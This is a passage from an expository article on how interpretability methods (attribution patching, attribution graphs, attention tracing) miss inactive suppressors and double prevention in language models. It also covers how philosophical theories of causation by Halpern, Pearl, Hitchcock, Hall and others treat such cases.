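The multi-step version can therefore find a double preventer that the gradient misses. It can't find S under zero ablation, because the true effect of ablating S is zero. It also brings P's score closer to the true ablation effect, which makes the primary component harder to notice. Even a perfect estimate of the effect of ablating one component at a time would miss the same components as the ablation itself.

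A different approach is to measure a few effects directly and use the results to correct the remaining estimates. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) noticed that the errors on a single prompt often have the same sign. They patch a small sample of components, calculate the median error and add it to every estimate they haven't checked. They use their remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimated effects.

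With 256 measurements per layer in Gemma-2-9B, this correction reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time measuring only the components with the largest estimates. It took one to two seconds per layer. But a correction that shifts every estimate equally can't single out D. A component with a score of zero would be measured only by chance, and in Qwen3-32B the 256 measurements cover only 1% of a layer's neurons. The median is also meant to give little weight to a few unusually large errors, such as the one for D.

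When Zhang and colleagues analysed many prompts of the same kind, they instead learned a separate correction for each head from earlier prompts. This could work for D if its score were wrong in the same way each time. The corrections reduced the error in the heads' average effects by 75% to 79% on factual completion, but increased it by 52% on name completion in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers measure the heads with the largest scores first, and on factual completion they measured only 13% to 18% of the heads. A double preventer that always scores zero would come last, so its error would probably remain unknown.

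### How an attribution graph is built

Gradients give each component a score. An *attribution graph* also tries to show how the components influence one another on a particular prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one in four stages:

1. Train a second network to reproduce what the model's MLP layers write, using features that are mostly inactive. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to all later ones.
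2. Run the original model on a prompt. Freeze its attention weights and the divisors used in normalisation, and add error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce. The substitute then has the same activations and output as the model on that prompt.
3. Draw an edge from each active feature to each later feature or output token it affects. The edge's value is the source feature's activation times the weight of the connection.
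4. Remove the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes while losing about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains.

The researchers froze the other sources of nonlinearity, so a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges, and each edge shows how much its source contributed. They then tested the graph by changing features in the original model. On average, the graph predicted reasonably well how ablating one feature would affect another, with a rank correlation of 0.72. Its predictions were worse for features many layers later.

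Suppression between active features appears as a negative edge. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph of an 18-layer model contains basketball features with positive edges to "basketball" and negative edges to "football". Whether even these edges stay in the graph depends on how the researchers simplify it. They choose which nodes to keep by adding up the strength of all paths to the output. If they first take the absolute value of each edge, an active suppressor can rank highly, but if they set negative edges to zero, it may disappear.

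An attribution graph omits inactive suppressors from the start. In the toy double-prevention circuit, if we treat the constant 1 in each formula as an input from the prompt, T receives 1 from the prompt and 0 × −2 = 0 from S. These inputs add up to T's activation exactly. D sends −2 to S, but S is inactive, so the graph contains neither S nor this edge. This leaves D with no path to the output, so pruning removes it as irrelevant. By the usual accounting, the graph fully explains T, but it leaves out D, on which T depends.

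| State on the prompt | What the graph can contain |
|---|---|
| S active, T weakened but still active | A negative edge from S to T |
| S active, T silenced | S, but not T |
| D active, S silenced, T active | D and T, but not the connection through S |

### Finding features that are not active

Ameisen and colleagues recognise this problem. Their method is practical because it includes only active features, which in Claude 3.5 Haiku average 235 out of 30 million on each token. They can add an inactive feature to a graph if they already suspect it matters, but then they lose the method's main advantage, its ability to reveal mechanisms nobody expected.

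Studying the connections across all prompts doesn't solve the problem either. The weight between two features exists whether or not they are active, so a connection from D to S would be visible. But with millions of features sharing the residual stream, many pairs have large weights and never affect each other in practice. To filter out these accidental connections, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each weight by

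average(a_s × a_t) / average(a_t),

where a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and target features. If the source always silences the target, the two are never active together. The product is always zero, so the filter removes precisely the connections with the strongest suppression.

The same floor at zero makes inhibition hard to see in image-recognition networks. Researchers usually explain a neuron by collecting the images that activate it most strongly, but these tend to contain little that inhibits it. The images that activate it least don't help either, because with ReLU, the neuron's activation is zero both for an image that provides no excitation and for one that provides excitation of 5 and inhibition of 6. Small changes to either image leave the activation at zero, so the gradient can't distinguish them.

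Hamblin and colleagues therefore look for images that strongly excite and inhibit a feature at the same time, which they call *maximally tense images*. Excitation of 5 and inhibition of 4 give an activation of 1, the same as weak excitation alone, but analyzing such an image can separate the positive and negative contributions. For an attribution graph, the equivalent would be choosing prompts on which S weakens T without silencing it. Superposition can produce the same mixture of excitation and inhibition, so a tense image is only a starting point for further analysis.

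Another approach is to compare two similar prompts and keep every feature that is active on at least one of them. A suppressor that is inactive on the first prompt may be active on the second. Ameisen and colleagues expect such pairs to be important in many analyses, but choosing the second prompt usually requires some idea of what is missing.

They also suggest a more automatic search for features that are "one ablation away" from being active. This would find S in the toy circuit, since removing D activates S. At 235 active features per token, a 20-token prompt would require about 4,700 ablations, one for each active feature. But the search would fail if two double preventers were each strong enough to silence S, because after either one was removed, the other would still silence S.

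### The known-answer circuit

The best-known example of double prevention in a language model comes from comparing two prompts. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked about Michael Jordan, its "can't answer" features are inactive, so an ordinary attribution graph omits them. The graph can show how "Michael Jordan" leads to "basketball", but not why the model answers instead of apologising. The same features are active when the model is asked about Michael Batkin, so the researchers could examine what had suppressed them in the first prompt.

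Because refusal is the default, the features for familiar people and questions (D) only need to suppress the "can't answer" features (S). Other features supply the answer, "basketball".

This separation could also explain some hallucinations. D might become active because a name is familiar, even though the model doesn't know the fact asked for. S would then be inactive when it should be active, and the model would output a guess as if it were an answer. Lindsey and colleagues hypothesise that many hallucinations arise from this kind of misplaced suppression.

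They deliberately produced such a failure by activating D on the Batkin question. Their steering tests support the claim that D can control whether the model attempts an answer, but the tests are weaker evidence about hallucinations in normal use because the interventions were so strong. To explain a particular hallucination, one would need to find D active on that prompt without any intervention, and check that weakening D by a realistic amount activates S and leads to a refusal.

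Ameisen and colleagues point out that explaining the hallucination requires knowing what kept the "can't answer" features inactive. An attribution graph of the hallucination alone would only trace the guess back to the features that promoted it.

Earlier work had found related features in other models. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identifies directions in a model's activations that distinguish people, films and other entities the model can recall facts about from those it can't. Steering with these directions made a chat model refuse questions about known entities and invent answers about unknown ones. The directions came from the base model, which had not yet been trained as a chat assistant, so chat training may have connected refusal to a distinction that already existed.

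These results and the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku agree that a signal of familiarity affects whether a model answers, but the results don't establish the same circuit. Steering towards "known" could lead to an answer by suppressing a default refusal, which would be double prevention, or by promoting the answer directly. An experiment could distinguish these by holding the refusal features at their original activity while steering. If double prevention is responsible, most of the effect should disappear.

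*Do I Know This Entity?* also reports that the directions for unknown entities reduce the attention of the heads that normally retrieve facts about an entity. This suppression interferes with finding the answer, whereas in the Haiku circuit, familiarity removes an obstacle to answering. Both mechanisms could exist in the same model, so if steering changed the final answer, that change alone wouldn't show which one was responsible.

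### Explaining where heads attend

An ordinary attribution graph can't represent this second mechanism because it treats the attention weights as fixed. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku connects the first "Sally" to the output "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model attended to that word. Similarly, a graph would show the name movers copying "Mary" but not how S-inhibition reduced their attention to "John".

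Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend the method to attention. A head's attention score for a position comes from multiplying its query by the key there. If both are sums of features, the score is also a sum, with one term for each pair:

score = Σ q_i × k_j × w_ij + terms for biases and errors,

where q_i is the activity of a feature at the position that attends, k_j is the activity of a feature at the position it may attend to, and w_ij is the head's weight for that pair. A negative term means that the two features reduce attention. The score has no floor at zero, so a negative term remains visible in full even if the head ends up ignoring the position.

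To connect these scores to the graph, Kamath and colleagues calculate how much each head contributes to each edge. They use features of the whole residual stream at every layer instead of features that replace the MLP layers. This keeps the number of possible routes through attention heads manageable, but effects passing through MLP layers are no longer linear, so those edges may be less reliable.

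In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads attend to "Sally" partly because features at both positions represent the name of an aunt or uncle. Weakening that feature at "Sally" stopped the model from repeating the name, but the researchers had to intervene on 3% to 10% of the model's heads because other heads compensated by attending to "Sally". When they froze the attention of these other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. The graph of the undisturbed run doesn't include this compensation either, since the compensating heads weren't originally attending to "Sally".

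A question about bananas is a clearer case of suppression. The model answers "Yes" when asked to confirm that a banana is yellow and "No" when the question says red. One group of heads responds when the colour and the object match, and another when they don't. "Yellow" and "banana" together raise the attention scores of the first group and lower those of the second, while "red" and "banana" do the reverse. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No", even with moderate steering. Changing "No" to "Yes" by acting on the matching heads took stronger steering.

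These negative terms are available for every position, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to pick out the important ones. They start from an edge in the graph and inspect the heads that carry it. A head's contribution to an edge is proportional to the attention it gives to the source, so if suppression has reduced that attention to zero, there is no edge to inspect.

A position can also lose attention without any negative term, because attention weights must sum to one. If two positions each have a score of 2, each gets half the attention. Raising the first score to 4 reduces the second position's share to 12%, although the second score is unchanged. Explaining this loss requires comparing the scores at both positions.

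## How do formal causal models represent suppression?

Ablating a component shows what happens without it, but whether the component counts as a cause of the output depends on what "cause" means. One-at-a-time ablation relies on the simplest definition, that a cause is something without which the outcome would not have happened. Formal theories of causation make this definition precise and then revise it to address cases where it fails, many of which involve suppression.

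### Structural equations and neuron diagrams

A *structural equation* gives the value of one variable in terms of others. For double prevention, let each variable be 1 when a component is active and 0 when it is silent, and let E stand for whatever drives the suppressor:

S = E and not D

T = not S.

The suppressor is active if something drives it and the double preventer doesn't stop it. Assuming something else drives the target, the target is active unless the suppressor is.

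In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2005) compare the equals sign in these equations to assignment in a programming language, so changing S changes T but not the reverse. To intervene on S, we replace its equation with S = 1 or S = 0 and recompute everything that depends on it. Activation patching does the same to a network. The equations must not form a loop, so that every intervention has exactly one result. A single pass through a transformer meets this requirement because each layer takes input only from earlier layers.

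Philosophers often draw such cases as *neuron diagrams*. Despite the name, a circle can stand for any event, and a filled circle means that the event happened. A stimulating link makes the next circle fire, while an inhibitory link stops it from firing even if something else stimulates it. In a diagram of double prevention, E stimulates S, D inhibits S, and S inhibits T.

Some connections fit neither type because they excite in some conditions and inhibit in others. Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, gives the example of a neuron that fires if exactly one of two others fires. Each of the two excites it when the other is silent and inhibits it when the other is active. Similarly, "banana" raises or lowers the attention scores of the colour-matching heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku depending on the colour in the question. A graph of structural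 equations avoids the problem because its arrows show only that one variable depends on another, while the equations specify how.

### Double prevention under the but-for test

The *but-for test*, which comes from law, counts an event as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Suppose E = 1 and D = 1, so S = 0 and T = 1. To apply the test, we change each variable in turn and recompute the rest.

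| Change | S | T | Does T depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | |
| D to 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| S to 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| E to 0 | 0 | 1 | No |

The test finds D, and it also finds the silence of S, which zero ablation misses.

E fails the but-for test, although D matters only because E is active. A list of but-for causes therefore leaves out E, which we need to know about to predict D's effect on another prompt.

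### The boulder and the hiker

So far, E and D have been independent. In the earlier example of the boulder and the hiker, however, the threat (E, the falling boulder) also triggers the defence against it (D, the hiker's ducking). S is the boulder hitting him, and T is his survival. We only need to add the equation

D = E.

Dependence is not *transitive*. With E = 1, T depends on D and D depends on E, but T doesn't depend on E, because setting E to 0 leaves S at 0 and T at 1.

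David Lewis counted any chain of dependences as causation, which makes causation transitive by definition. He did this to handle cases with a backup. In Hitchcock's version, a trainee assassin shoots the victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The victim's death doesn't depend on the trainee's shot, but it depends on the bullet in flight, which depends on the shot. The same reasoning commits Lewis to saying that the boulder saved the hiker's life.

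Hitchcock separates the two cases using *active routes*. A route from one variable to another is active if the second still depends on the first when we hold every intermediate variable outside that route at its actual value. The trainee affects the victim both directly and through the supervisor. If we hold the supervisor at "doesn't shoot", the victim's death depends on whether the trainee shoots, so the direct route is active and the trainee's shot is a cause.

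In the boulder case, one route runs from E through S to T. If we hold D at 1, changing E doesn't change T, so this route is inactive. The other route runs from E through D and S to T. It contains every intermediate variable, so we hold nothing fixed, and T doesn't depend on E. Because neither route is active, the boulder is not a cause of the hiker's survival.

This verdict is fragile. Hitchcock considers adding a variable N for whether the boulder reaches a point one metre from the hiker's head, when it is too late to duck. The equations become

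N = E

S = N and not D.

If we hold N at 1 and set E to 0, the hiker doesn't duck and the boulder hits him. The route through D is now active, which makes the boulder's fall a cause of his survival. Hitchcock replies that N doesn't belong in the model, because running the test means imagining a boulder near the hiker's head that never fell.

That reply is weaker for a neural network, where we can hold N at 1 while changing E by ordinary path patching. We patch what D receives from E and leave what S receives unchanged. This would show that E protects T through D, while ablating E would show no overall effect because E also creates the threat. Both results are correct, so it is better to report both than to ask only whether E is a cause.

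### When does a chain of dependence hold?

Halpern, in *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive*, gives an exact condition for causality to be transitive along a chain from X through Y to Z. Some other value of X must give Y a value that, together with the new value of X, changes Z. The boulder case fails this condition because setting E to 0 makes D = 0, but T is still 1 when both are 0. The condition is little help in advance, because checking it requires nearly the same calculation as checking whether Z depends on X.

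A second set of conditions, which Mueller applies to neural networks, is easier to use. If Z depends on Y, then Z also depends on X if

- some value of X can produce each possible value of Y, and
- every path from X to Z passes through Y.

The boulder case violates the second condition because the boulder can affect the hiker without going through his decision to duck. *Why so? or Why no?* (2009), which uses causal models to explain the results of database queries, also finds that causation is transitive when the first event affects the last only through the intermediate one.

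When variables have more than two values, but-for dependence may not be transitive, even if the first variable affects the last only through the middle one. In a standard example, a dog bites a bomber's right hand, so he pushes the detonator with his left hand instead. The bite affects the explosion only through his push, which has three possible values: none, right hand and left hand. The push depends on the bite, and the explosion depends on the push, because the bomb wouldn't go off without one. But the explosion doesn't depend on the bite, because the bite only changes which hand he uses and the bomb explodes either way.

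A double preventer can create the same pattern. Take

D = 0.6 + 0.4A, S = max(0, 1 − 2D), T = max(0, 1 − 2S),

where A lies between 0 and 1. With A = 1, D is 1, S is silent and T is 1. Setting D to 0 would lower T to 0, and removing A does lower D. But D falls only to 0.6, which is still enough to silence S, so T doesn't change. All of A's influence passes through D, yet T doesn't depend on A.

This also weakens Mueller's suggestion that chains would be transitive if the intermediate step were the whole residual stream. The residual stream after a layer satisfies the condition about paths. But changing a single earlier head can produce only a small fraction of the stream's possible values, so a later component may depend on the stream without depending on that head.

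### The modified Halpern–Pearl definition

The but-for test also fails in the backup case, where

B = not P

output = P or B.

With P = 1, removing P leaves the output at 1, so the test says that P is not a cause.

Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition meant to deal with such cases in 2001 and updated it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, made it simpler. A set of variables X with values x is an *actual cause* of an outcome, in a given model and situation, if it meets three conditions:

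1. **Both happened.** X actually had the values x, and the outcome actually occurred.
2. **X made a difference.** There are other values for X, and a possibly empty set W of other variables, such that the outcome would not have occurred if X had taken the new values while W kept its actual values.
3. **Nothing in X is superfluous.** No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The variables in W are the *witnesses*, though Halpern uses the word for the combination of W, its actual values and the new values of X. If W is empty, the second condition is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause.

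In the backup case, P is a cause because the output depends on P when we hold B, the witness, at 0. In the boulder case, E is not a cause because T stays at 1 when we change E, whether we hold D, S, both or neither fixed.

The third condition matters when two double preventers, D1 and D2, can each silence S. If only one is removed, the other still silences S under any witness, but removing both activates S and lowers T. Under the definition, D1 and D2 together are therefore a cause, and each is *part of a cause*.

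| Case | Suspected cause | But-for test | Modified definition | Witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double prevention | D | Cause | Cause | None needed |
| Double prevention | E | Not a cause | Not a cause | None works |
| Boulder | E | Not a cause | Not a cause | None works |
| Backup | P | Not a cause | Cause | B, held at 0 |
| Two double preventers | D1 | Not a cause | Part of a cause | None needed once D2 is included |

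The choice of witness explains why different experiments find different components. To measure a component's direct effect on the output, researchers freeze all the other components, in effect making them all witnesses. This finds P, because B can't take over, but misses D, because D affects T only by changing S, which is frozen. Ordinary ablation freezes nothing, so it finds D and misses P. To find both kinds of component in one circuit, an experiment would have to freeze some components and leave others free.

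Finding the right witness set may be slow. If the variables are GPT-2 small's 144 heads, testing one head leaves 143 others, which can form about 10^43 witness sets. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable is a cause is NP-complete, so no known method avoids an exponentially long search in the worst case. Practical methods can instead estimate a component's effect by averaging over a sample of witness sets.

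Witnesses don't need to lie on a single route. Suppose that A activates both D1 and D2, and that either can silence S. Removing A deactivates both, so S becomes active and T falls. But if we test the route through either one while holding the other at its actual value, T doesn't change, because the other still silences S. So neither route is active under Hitchcock's definition, even though T depends on A. Halpern makes this objection using a circuit of the same shape, and it also applies to path patching that tests one path at a time. The modified definition correctly counts A as a cause because it doesn't require us to hold any variable fixed.

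### A case that the equations cannot settle

Halpern also discusses a case that his own definition seems to get wrong. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives. In our notation, D is the antidote and E is the poison, and now

E = D.

Without the antidote there would have been no poison, so the victim would still have survived. But if we hold the poison at its actual value and remove the antidote, the victim dies. Under the definition, the antidote is therefore a cause of his survival, although it only neutralised a threat that it had led to.

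Changing how the definition treats suppression can't fix this, because the equations are the same as in the backup case. If B stands for "no poison", then B = not D, and the victim survives if D or B is true. Replacing D with P gives the backup circuit, so any definition that uses only the equations must give the same result for both. Most people, however, would call the primary component a cause but would not call the antidote one.

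Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concludes that causation must involve more than structural equations, and adds information about which states are normal. The witness in the poison case seems less normal than the one in the backup case, because it keeps a component active after the only thing that activated it has been removed, while the backup witness keeps a component silent. Applying this to a network would require deciding whether silence is a component's normal state.

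### Where the earlier definitions differ

The 2001 and 2005 versions let us set witnesses to values they didn't actually have. Without restrictions, this would produce far too many causes, so both versions require the outcome to still occur under these changes when the suspected cause has its actual value, even if we restore some of the other variables to their actual values. The 2005 version also requires the outcome to occur if we make only some of the changes.

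Halpern illustrates the reason for this update with a prisoner who dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. A loads B's gun and B doesn't shoot, but C loads and shoots his, and the prisoner dies. The original definition counts A's loading as a cause because it would have mattered if B had shot and C had not. The update also requires that the prisoner still die if only C's action changes. He would survive in that case, so A's loading is not a cause.

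*Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) objects that the updated condition is more complicated and comes with no argument that it captures what it means for a cause to be sufficient. The modified definition needs no such condition because it holds witnesses only at their actual values.

The versions differ most clearly on double prevention when there is no threat. Suppose E = 0 and D = 1, so D is active but nothing is driving the suppressor. Removing D changes nothing, even with witnesses held fixed. Under both older versions, D is still a cause of T, because removing it would have changed T if E had been active. Under the modified definition, D's activity is only part of a cause, which also includes E's inactivity.

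In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, a prompt that mentions Michael Jordan without asking anything may activate the features for known names while nothing activates the "can't answer" features they suppress. Under the older definitions, the known-name features would still count as preventing a refusal. That describes what the features can do, but it poorly explains why the model didn't refuse on that prompt.

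The versions also differ on two double preventers that each silence S. Each one is a cause under the older definitions but part of a cause under the modified definition. Halpern proves that anything the modified definition counts as part of a cause is a cause under both earlier versions, so switching to the modified definition can remove components from the list of causes but cannot add any. The modified version suits ablation studies better, because labeling a component "part of a cause" indicates that removing it alone may have no effect.

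### Activations are not just on or off

Halpern's definition assumes that each variable has finitely many possible values, but activations are continuous. We can still write the equations:

S = max(0, E − 2D), T = max(0, 1 − 2S).

With E = D = 1, S is 0 and T is 1, as before. Lowering E to 0 changes neither S nor T. But raising E to 3 overwhelms the double preventer, so S rises to 1 and T falls to 0. E = 1 therefore passes the but-for test after all. Whether E is a cause depends on whether we allow it to take the value 3.

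The allowed values of one component can also determine whether another is a cause. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. If Julie could have given nothing, that change alone would have saved Bob, so Julie is a cause and Jane is not part of one. If Julie had to give at least half a dose, Bob survives only if both women give less, so both become part of a cause. Dyrkolbotn objects that Jane's responsibility shouldn't depend on what else Julie could have done.

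For two double preventers, this is the choice between zero ablation and resample ablation. Let

S = max(0, 1 − D1 − D2),

with D1 = 0.5 and D2 = 1, and let T depend on S as before. Zero-ablating D2 raises S to 0.5 and silences T, so D2 is a cause on its own and D1 gets no credit. But suppose that D2 falls only to 0.5 on the contrast input, while D1 falls to 0. Replacing either one with its contrast value leaves S silent, and replacing both activates it. If we allow only the clean and contrast values, D1 and D2 are each part of a cause.

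It is also difficult to decide what counts as a change in the outcome. If the outcome is "T is exactly 1", it doesn't occur when T drops to 0.999. Nearly every earlier component in a transformer has a tiny effect on T, so nearly all of them would be causes. Hitchcock suggests requiring a substantial change, though this makes the definition less precise.

A causal claim is clearer when it states the alternatives. In an example from Halpern and Pearl, heavy rain in April prevents a forest fire in May, and lightning then starts one in June. The rain caused a fire in June rather than in May, but it didn't cause the forest to burn. A suppressor that only weakens its target is similar. If T = max(0, 3 − 2S) and S can be 0 or 1, then S = 1 is a cause of T being 1 rather than 3. It is not a cause of T being active, because T would also have been active with S = 0. A claim about suppression should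 therefore give the suppressor's actual and replacement values and the resulting change in its target.

### What the model has to include

A causal model can give the right answer to every but-for question about its variables and still describe the mechanism wrongly. If we leave out S by substituting its equation into the one for T, we get

T = D or not E.

On a prompt where E is always active, this reduces to T = D, which makes double prevention look like plain promotion. It is correct that D is a cause, but the simplified model makes wrong predictions when E is inactive.

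| Situation | T with the full model | T if we assume T = D |
|---|---|---|
| D removed, E active | 0 | 0 |
| D removed, E silent | 1 | 0 |
| D and S removed, E active | 1 | 0 |

The middle row shows that testing D on one kind of prompt can make an occasional effect look permanent. The last row requires an intervention on S, so a researcher whose model omits S wouldn't know to try it.

Leaving out a backup is worse because it changes the verdict. Without B, the equation for the output becomes "P or not P", which is always 1. There is then no witness to hold fixed, and P is not a cause under any of the definitions. Halpern and Pearl illustrate the general point with a case in which Suzy's rock breaks the bottle just before Billy's would have. In a model that records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, the two throws play the same role. To distinguish them, the model needs a variable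 whose value depends on which throw broke the bottle, such as "Billy's rock hits the bottle", which Suzy's hit suppresses.

We can't always infer the missing variable from behaviour. *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (Walkingshaw and Erwig, 2011) describes a general and a major who both order a private to charge. In one diagram, both orders stimulate the private directly. In another, the general's order inhibits the major's before it can take effect. The private behaves identically in both diagrams for every combination of orders, but either order counts as a cause in the first, while only the general's does in the second. We would have to look at the intermediate step to tell the diagrams apart, just as we have to record S or B in a network.

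Adding variables can also change the answer. Take the two double preventers again, and suppose there is a third component, R, that D2 activates unless D1 is active. D1 silences S directly, while D2 does so only through R:

R = D2 and not D1

S = E and not (D1 or R).

S still responds to D1 and D2 as it did before. But when both are active, R is silent, and if we hold R silent and remove D1, S activates. D1 is therefore now a cause on its own, and D2 is no longer part of any cause. Halpern makes a similar change to a model of a forest fire that either lightning or a match could have started, and argues that the new verdict is right if we care how the fire came about. In a neural network, we can check whether a component like R exists, and we should add it to the causal model only if it does.

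Hitchcock gives three requirements for an appropriate model. First, it must not imply anything false about what would happen under an intervention, which researchers can test directly in a network. Second, it must not treat two descriptions of the same event as cause and effect, so it shouldn't include both an attention head and the layer containing it as if they were separate. Third, it must leave out possibilities too remote to take seriously. For a network, we could compare each replacement value, and the combination of values we hold fixed, with the activations on ordinary text. For example, S and E may each be 1 on many prompts, but if S is never active when E is inactive, setting S to 1 and E to 0 puts the network in a state it never normally reaches.

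## Is double prevention a kind of causation?

We can work out from structural equations that removing D would lower T. Whether D causes T's activity or only allows it is a further question. Philosophers have mostly discussed it through examples unrelated to neural networks, and much of the debate concerns one about an escort pilot.

### The escort pilot

Hall (2004), in *Two Concepts of Causation*, imagines Suzy flying a bomber towards a target while Billy escorts her in a fighter. Billy spots an enemy pilot and shoots him down. If Billy hadn't fired, the enemy would have shot Suzy down and prevented the bombing. Billy's shot is D, the enemy's attack is S and the bombing is T.

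The bombing depends on the shot, and it seems natural to give Billy some of the credit. But it seems strange to say that the shot caused the bombing if the two men fight hundreds of miles from Suzy, who never notices, and the fight has no effect on her flight. The people Hall informally asked disagreed about the case, so he turns to three general principles about causation, each of which conflicts with the claim that dependence is enough for causation.

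*Locality* requires an unbroken chain of events in space and time between a cause and its effect. Nothing travels from Billy's fight to Suzy's plane. We might try to fill the gap with absences, such as the enemy's failure to approach and his failure to fire. Hall replies that even if absences have locations, these would lie where the enemy would have met Suzy, which could be off her actual route because she might have swerved to escape him.

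According to *intrinsicness*, if we copy an effect and all its causes exactly, under the same laws of nature, the copies are also related as cause and effect, whatever happens elsewhere. Suppose the enemy was waiting for his base to radio instructions, which would have sent him after Suzy. If the base would instead have called him home, Billy fires the same shot and Suzy flies the same route, but she is never in danger, so the bombing no longer depends on the shot. Whether the shot counts as a cause therefore depends on the intentions of people at a distant base who never sent an order. We could keep the principle by counting those intentions among the causes of the bombing, but Hall finds that absurd.

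The last principle is *transitivity*. If the enemy's alarm clock hadn't rung that morning, he would have overslept and Billy would have had nobody to shoot. The shot depends on the alarm and the bombing depends on the shot, so by transitivity the alarm would be a cause of the bombing. But the alarm only created a threat that Billy then removed, just as the boulder created a threat that the hiker avoided by ducking.

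### Dependence and production

Hall keeps all three principles and the claim that dependence is causation by holding that "cause" covers two relations. The but-for test detects *dependence*. *Production* is the relation between an event and whatever it helps to bring about, and only production has to be local, intrinsic and transitive. In the backup circuit, P produces the output although the output doesn't depend on P, while in double prevention, T depends on D although D doesn't produce T.

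Hall defines production in terms of the events happening at some moment before the effect. A set of those events is *minimally sufficient* if the effect would have followed had only they happened, and no smaller part of the set would have been enough. When there is exactly one such set, its members are, to a first approximation, the producers. Billy's shot is not in the set for the bombing, because Suzy's flight is enough by itself. If nothing else had been happening, there would have been no enemy that needed stopping.

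This first version fails when the same thing drives both the target and its suppressor. Let C drive T through an intermediate component M, and let C also drive S:

M = C

S = C and not D

T = M and not S.

C alone is no longer sufficient for T, because it also activates S. The only minimally sufficient set contains both C and D, so D would count as a producer by that test alone. Hall therefore adds a check on the intermediate steps. Just before T becomes active, M is sufficient by itself, and M comes from C alone. Tracing back from T step by step leads to C and not to D, so D is not a producer. This check matters for language models, where one prompt can activate both an answer and the features that would suppress it.

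The same circuit also shows that production depends on how finely we describe a system. If we draw a box around M, S and T, the box becomes active exactly when C and D are both active, so from outside C and D look like equal producers. Inside the box, D only silences a suppressor. Hall discusses a gate of this kind and accepts both descriptions, each at its own level. By the same reasoning, one researcher could correctly report that D helps produce an attention layer's output, while another who studied the heads inside the layer could correctly deny that D produces those heads' outputs.

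We also use dependence and production to answer different questions. In another of Hall's stories, Billy runs to stop Suzy from throwing a rock at a window, but he trips and the window breaks. We would cite Suzy's throw to explain what led up to the breakage, and Billy's trip to explain why the window broke even though he had set out to stop her. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, likewise, we would cite the basketball features to answer the first kind of question and the known-answer features to answer the second. Hall thinks dependence is what matters for decisions. Someone deciding whether to remove a component needs to know what would change without it, whether or not the component produces anything.

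Hall is less sure that there are exactly two concepts. He has no positive argument for sorting his principles into these two groups and calls the division a working hypothesis. In *Of Humean Bondage*, Hitchcock (2003) goes further and doubts that there is any single causal relation for a theory to capture. Kistler (2025) concludes in a survey, *Metaphysics of Causation*, that none of the main theories fully reduces causation to something else, although some separate useful concepts such as direct and indirect cause.

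### Guns and muscles

The escort pilot example makes double prevention look like a doubtful kind of causation, but *Causation by Disconnection* (Schaffer, 2000) uses examples that make it look ordinary. In a cocked gun, a small catch called the sear holds back a spring. Pulling the trigger moves the sear, the spring uncoils and drives the striker into the cartridge, and the gun fires. Pulling the trigger is about as clear a case of causation as we could find, even though it only stops the sear from holding back the spring and supplies none of the force that fires the bullet.

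Muscles work in a similar way. A protein called tropomyosin prevents the fibres from contracting until calcium stops it. A shot through the heart also kills by double prevention, since it stops the heart from preventing oxygen starvation in the brain. Anyone who denies that double prevention is causation therefore seems committed to saying that pulling a trigger doesn't cause a shot and that shooting people doesn't cause their deaths.

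Schaffer argues against theories on which a cause must be physically connected to its effect. Phil Dowe defends one such theory and describes prevention as "quasi-causation". On his view, the claim that Billy prevented the attack is about what genuine causal processes would have done if Billy hadn't fired. Quasi-causes can matter to us as much as causes do, so Dowe can still hold the gunman responsible. Philosophers disagree about absences throughout the debate. Hitchcock (2007) lists David Lewis and Schaffer among those who treat omissions as genuine causes, and Helen Beebee among those who don't.

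Denying that double prevention is causation creates a problem that is easiest to see in ethics. The legal philosopher Michael Moore holds that double prevention is never causation and that causing harm is worse than allowing it. But he admits that shooting someone through the heart seems as bad as stabbing them, so he has to put some double preventers into an extra category of "near-causes", which he can't define. Hall avoids this problem by counting dependence as causation, but he has to say, surprisingly, that the trigger doesn't help to produce the shot, at least when the description includes the sear.

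### Blocking and interrupting

*Two Concepts of Double Prevention* (Skow, 2023, *Ergo*) argues that both examples are right and that they differ in timing. When Billy fires, the enemy has not yet done anything to hinder Suzy, so the shot stops a preventer before it starts. Skow calls this *blocking*. When someone pulls the trigger, the sear is already holding back the spring, so the pull stops a preventer that is already at work. Skow calls this *interrupting*, and he claims that interrupting is causation and blocking is not.

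For Skow, whether double prevention is causation depends on whether the preventer was already holding back the process that leads to the effect. In a real case he discusses, Ross was in danger from a group of brothers, and someone sent a telegram to warn him. A judge telegraphed the operator not to deliver it, and the brothers killed Ross. The warning had not yet protected Ross when the judge stopped it, so this is blocking, and on Skow's view the judge's telegram was not a cause of the death. Many people will find this hard to accept.

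Skow's main argument is that Hall's principles conflict only with blocking. A preventer that is holding something back seems to need contact with it, as the sear has with the spring, so interrupting is local. Skow admits that this is not a proof. He also argues that interrupting can't produce failures of transitivity like the one in the alarm clock example, because in those cases the threat never gets started.

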